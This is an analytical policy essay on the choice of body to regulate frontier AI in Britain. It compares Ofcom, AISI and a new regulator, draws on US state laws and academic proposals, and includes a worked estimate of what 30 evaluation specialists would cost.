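The government had until 14 November to answer the human-rights report. Three days after that date, a law firm's article in *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) still described the reply as expected. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has accused ministers of lacking urgency and warned that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving industry means noticing the risks late (TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*). A reply to *Guardrails for growth* would normally come by mid-January 2027.

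10 Downing Street's statement of 30 November comes closest to an interim answer, and it leaves enforcement for later. It calls for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, but does not propose a regulator that could require developers to give them access. It asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluations. For now, ministers are also paying to strengthen AISI. The Budget added £500 million for several purposes, including tests of frontier AI and better cyber defences for schools, hospitals and councils.

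### Where legislators have placed frontier duties

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies on existing agencies to oversee frontier AI. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can sue developers for up to $1 million per violation. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

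The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have sent developers' reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency division. In negotiations with the governor, legislators agreed to send them instead to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department already examines companies' cybersecurity, has licensed cryptocurrency firms since 2015, and can charge companies for the cost of supervising them. The attorney general can still sue developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

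Illinois's SB 315 appears to follow California, with incident reports going to the state's emergency-management agency and the attorney general enforcing the duties.

None of these bodies is a content-harm regulator, though state attorneys general enforce online-safety laws among many others. This is limited evidence against using content regulators, because no American state has an equivalent of Ofcom or eSafety that legislators could have chosen. The First Amendment partly explains that absence, and it also gives legislators a reason to keep frontier AI rules away from any office that judges speech.

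The choice of agency shows how legislators in each state saw the danger. California's emergency agency, which also houses the state's cybersecurity centre, makes sense if the worst case is an attack on the power grid. New York chose its financial regulator, which is a good fit if the main job is to inspect large companies' internal controls. This is the best American example of extending an existing regulator, and the agency is used to examining companies that have not yet harmed a customer.

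Australia and the EU are fairer tests, because both had a content regulator and still chose a different body for frontier models (in the EU's case, a separate office in the same department). Neither seems to have published a detailed explanation of why it didn't use its content regulator. The obvious reason is that image abuse has little in common with AI agents escaping human control.

Regulators can also be reluctant to take on new areas. In a UK parliamentary hearing, a questioner recalled that Ofcom's first chair, David Currie, had not wanted it to regulate the internet because the subject was too controversial and complex. Ofcom now does so, which suggests that early reluctance doesn't necessarily prevent a regulator's remit from being extended later.

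### Proposals for a new agency, and the case against

Academics were proposing AI agencies well before frontier models existed. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer suggested an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) went further, proposing a federal agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until their makers had shown they were safe.

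In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a small group of experts who would advise other agencies, courts and legislators but enforce nothing themselves. AISI closely resembles this commission. Lord Holmes's AI (Regulation) Bill proposes something between an advisory body and a full regulator, an AI Authority that would check whether existing regulators were dealing with AI properly and look for gaps between them.

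The best argument for relying on sector regulators is that they know what can go wrong in their own industries. A medicines regulator understands a misread scan better than a general AI agency would. Ludlam and colleagues worry that a central body would lack specialist knowledge and treat every industry alike. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI. Ofcom, the data-protection regulator and the equality regulator told MPs and peers in February that they would prefer a coordinating body to a single super-regulator, according to Computer Weekly.

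The three regulators had a stake in the question, since a super-regulator would probably have taken over some of their work. Their argument is still convincing for AI in hospitals, banks and schools, but it is much weaker for a model that no industry has started using. In the Hugging Face case, a coordinating body could have brought all 13 regulators together and found that none had clear authority over an experiment in California.

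Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human-rights committee, argued at the same hearing that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. The comparison supports both sides. The medicines regulator can refuse approval, but it is a sector regulator and approves each drug for a stated use, while a frontier model has no single stated use. The MPs and peers could fairly conclude that Britain needs sector regulators for what people do with AI and a separate body for the most capable models.

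### Comparing the designs

| | Content-harm regulator | Separate frontier regulator | Institute advising several enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | New law, then hiring | New law, then perhaps a year to set up | Immediate where an institute exists |
| Cost | Specialists, with some shared lawyers and offices | Specialists, plus its own lawyers, offices and managers | Lowest at first, but each enforcer needs some AI staff |
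| Recruitment | Hard, because evaluators would join an agency known for other work | Easier, with a clear mission and special pay | Easiest for the institute, hard for the enforcers |
| Independence | Existing legal protection, along with existing enemies | Whatever the new law provides | Weak unless a statute protects the institute |
| Clarity of remit | Two very different missions | Good, if the law defines which models count | Clear for the institute, often unclear for enforcement |
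| Existing harm work | Could lose money and attention | Mostly safe, though some investigators may leave | Little change |

The British record suggests that using an existing regulator saves little time, though supporters usually expect it to start sooner. Ministers published their online-safety plans in April 2019, and Ofcom could not enforce the first illegal-content duties until March 2025, almost six years later. Parliament and ministers took more than four of those years to agree the law. By contrast, Australia opened the office that became eSafety about four months after parliament passed its founding law in 2015, and the US consumer-finance bureau took over its duties a year after Congress created it. Creating a new body can therefore add about a year to a process that is slow mainly for other reasons. The business committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session, so a British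 frontier regulator would probably not open before 2028 under either design.

An institute is much quicker to set up because it needs no legislation, but the lack of legislation is also its weakness, as AISI's position shows. Its funding also depends on politics. AISI's American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That is hardly enough to advise the FTC, several other federal agencies and 50 attorneys general.

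If an institute relies on several regulators for enforcement, a company can also exploit the divisions between them. Computer Weekly reports that Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, wanted regulators to be able to share information and carry out compulsory audits so that technology companies could not end up "running one regulator against another". AISI's advice would be of limited use if the data-protection regulator, Ofcom and the energy regulator each thought another should act on it.

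A separate regulator would have the clearest remit only if Parliament could define it. In the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, Rough (2026) points to continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. A definition based on the computing power used in training would be easy to apply but soon go out of date. One based on dangerous abilities would last longer, but somebody would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied.

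Existing British regulators also have a duty to consider economic growth, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Ofcom and two others to reconcile it with their safety objectives. A new frontier regulator could start without that duty, but Parliament might not agree to leave it out, since the business committee hopes that Britain will build an export industry in AI testing. An overseer that shared this hope could find it awkward to say publicly that a popular test doesn't work.

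### What 30 specialists would cost

Suppose Parliament gave Ofcom frontier AI duties and told it to hire 30 specialists in evaluation, containment and security. This example uses a round figure of £70 million for Ofcom's annual online-safety budget. Developers rarely publish total pay, so the example assumes London market pay of £300,000 a person, with a high estimate of £600,000 to allow for company shares. It adds 30% for pensions, employer taxes and office costs.

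Annual cost = 30 × £300,000 × 1.3 = £11.7 million

Share of budget = £11.7 million ÷ £70 million = 16.7%

| Pay per person | Annual cost of 30 people | Share of a £70 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| £145,000 (AISI's top rate) | £5.7 million | 8% |
| £300,000 (assumed market pay) | £11.7 million | 17% |
| £600,000 (high estimate) | £23.4 million | 33% |

The middle figure would rise to 23% if the budget were £50 million and fall to 12% if it were £100 million. None of these figures includes computing costs. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in its six-day inquiry at OpenAI, so ten such inquiries a year would add about $4 million.

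AISI's experience suggests that Ofcom might not have to pay the full market rate, because many good researchers accept less money in return for public service and early access to unreleased models. But it isn't clear that they would do so for a regulator best known for age checks on pornography sites, so Ofcom might have to pay more than AISI does for the same person.

The effect on existing work would depend on whether the team came with new funding. If an ordinary online-safety post costs Ofcom £100,000 a year in total, £11.7 million would pay for 117 of them. Without extra funding, Ofcom would lose nearly four posts dealing with harms such as intimate-image abuse for every frontier specialist it hired. The specialists would also earn several times as much as their colleagues, which would be a nontrivial problem for managers.

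Parliament could avoid most of this by charging frontier developers a separate fee and forbidding Ofcom to spend it on anything but overseeing them. Ten companies sharing the cost equally would pay £1.17 million each. But the fee could pay for the same 30 people at a new regulator, so affordability is not a strong reason to choose Ofcom.
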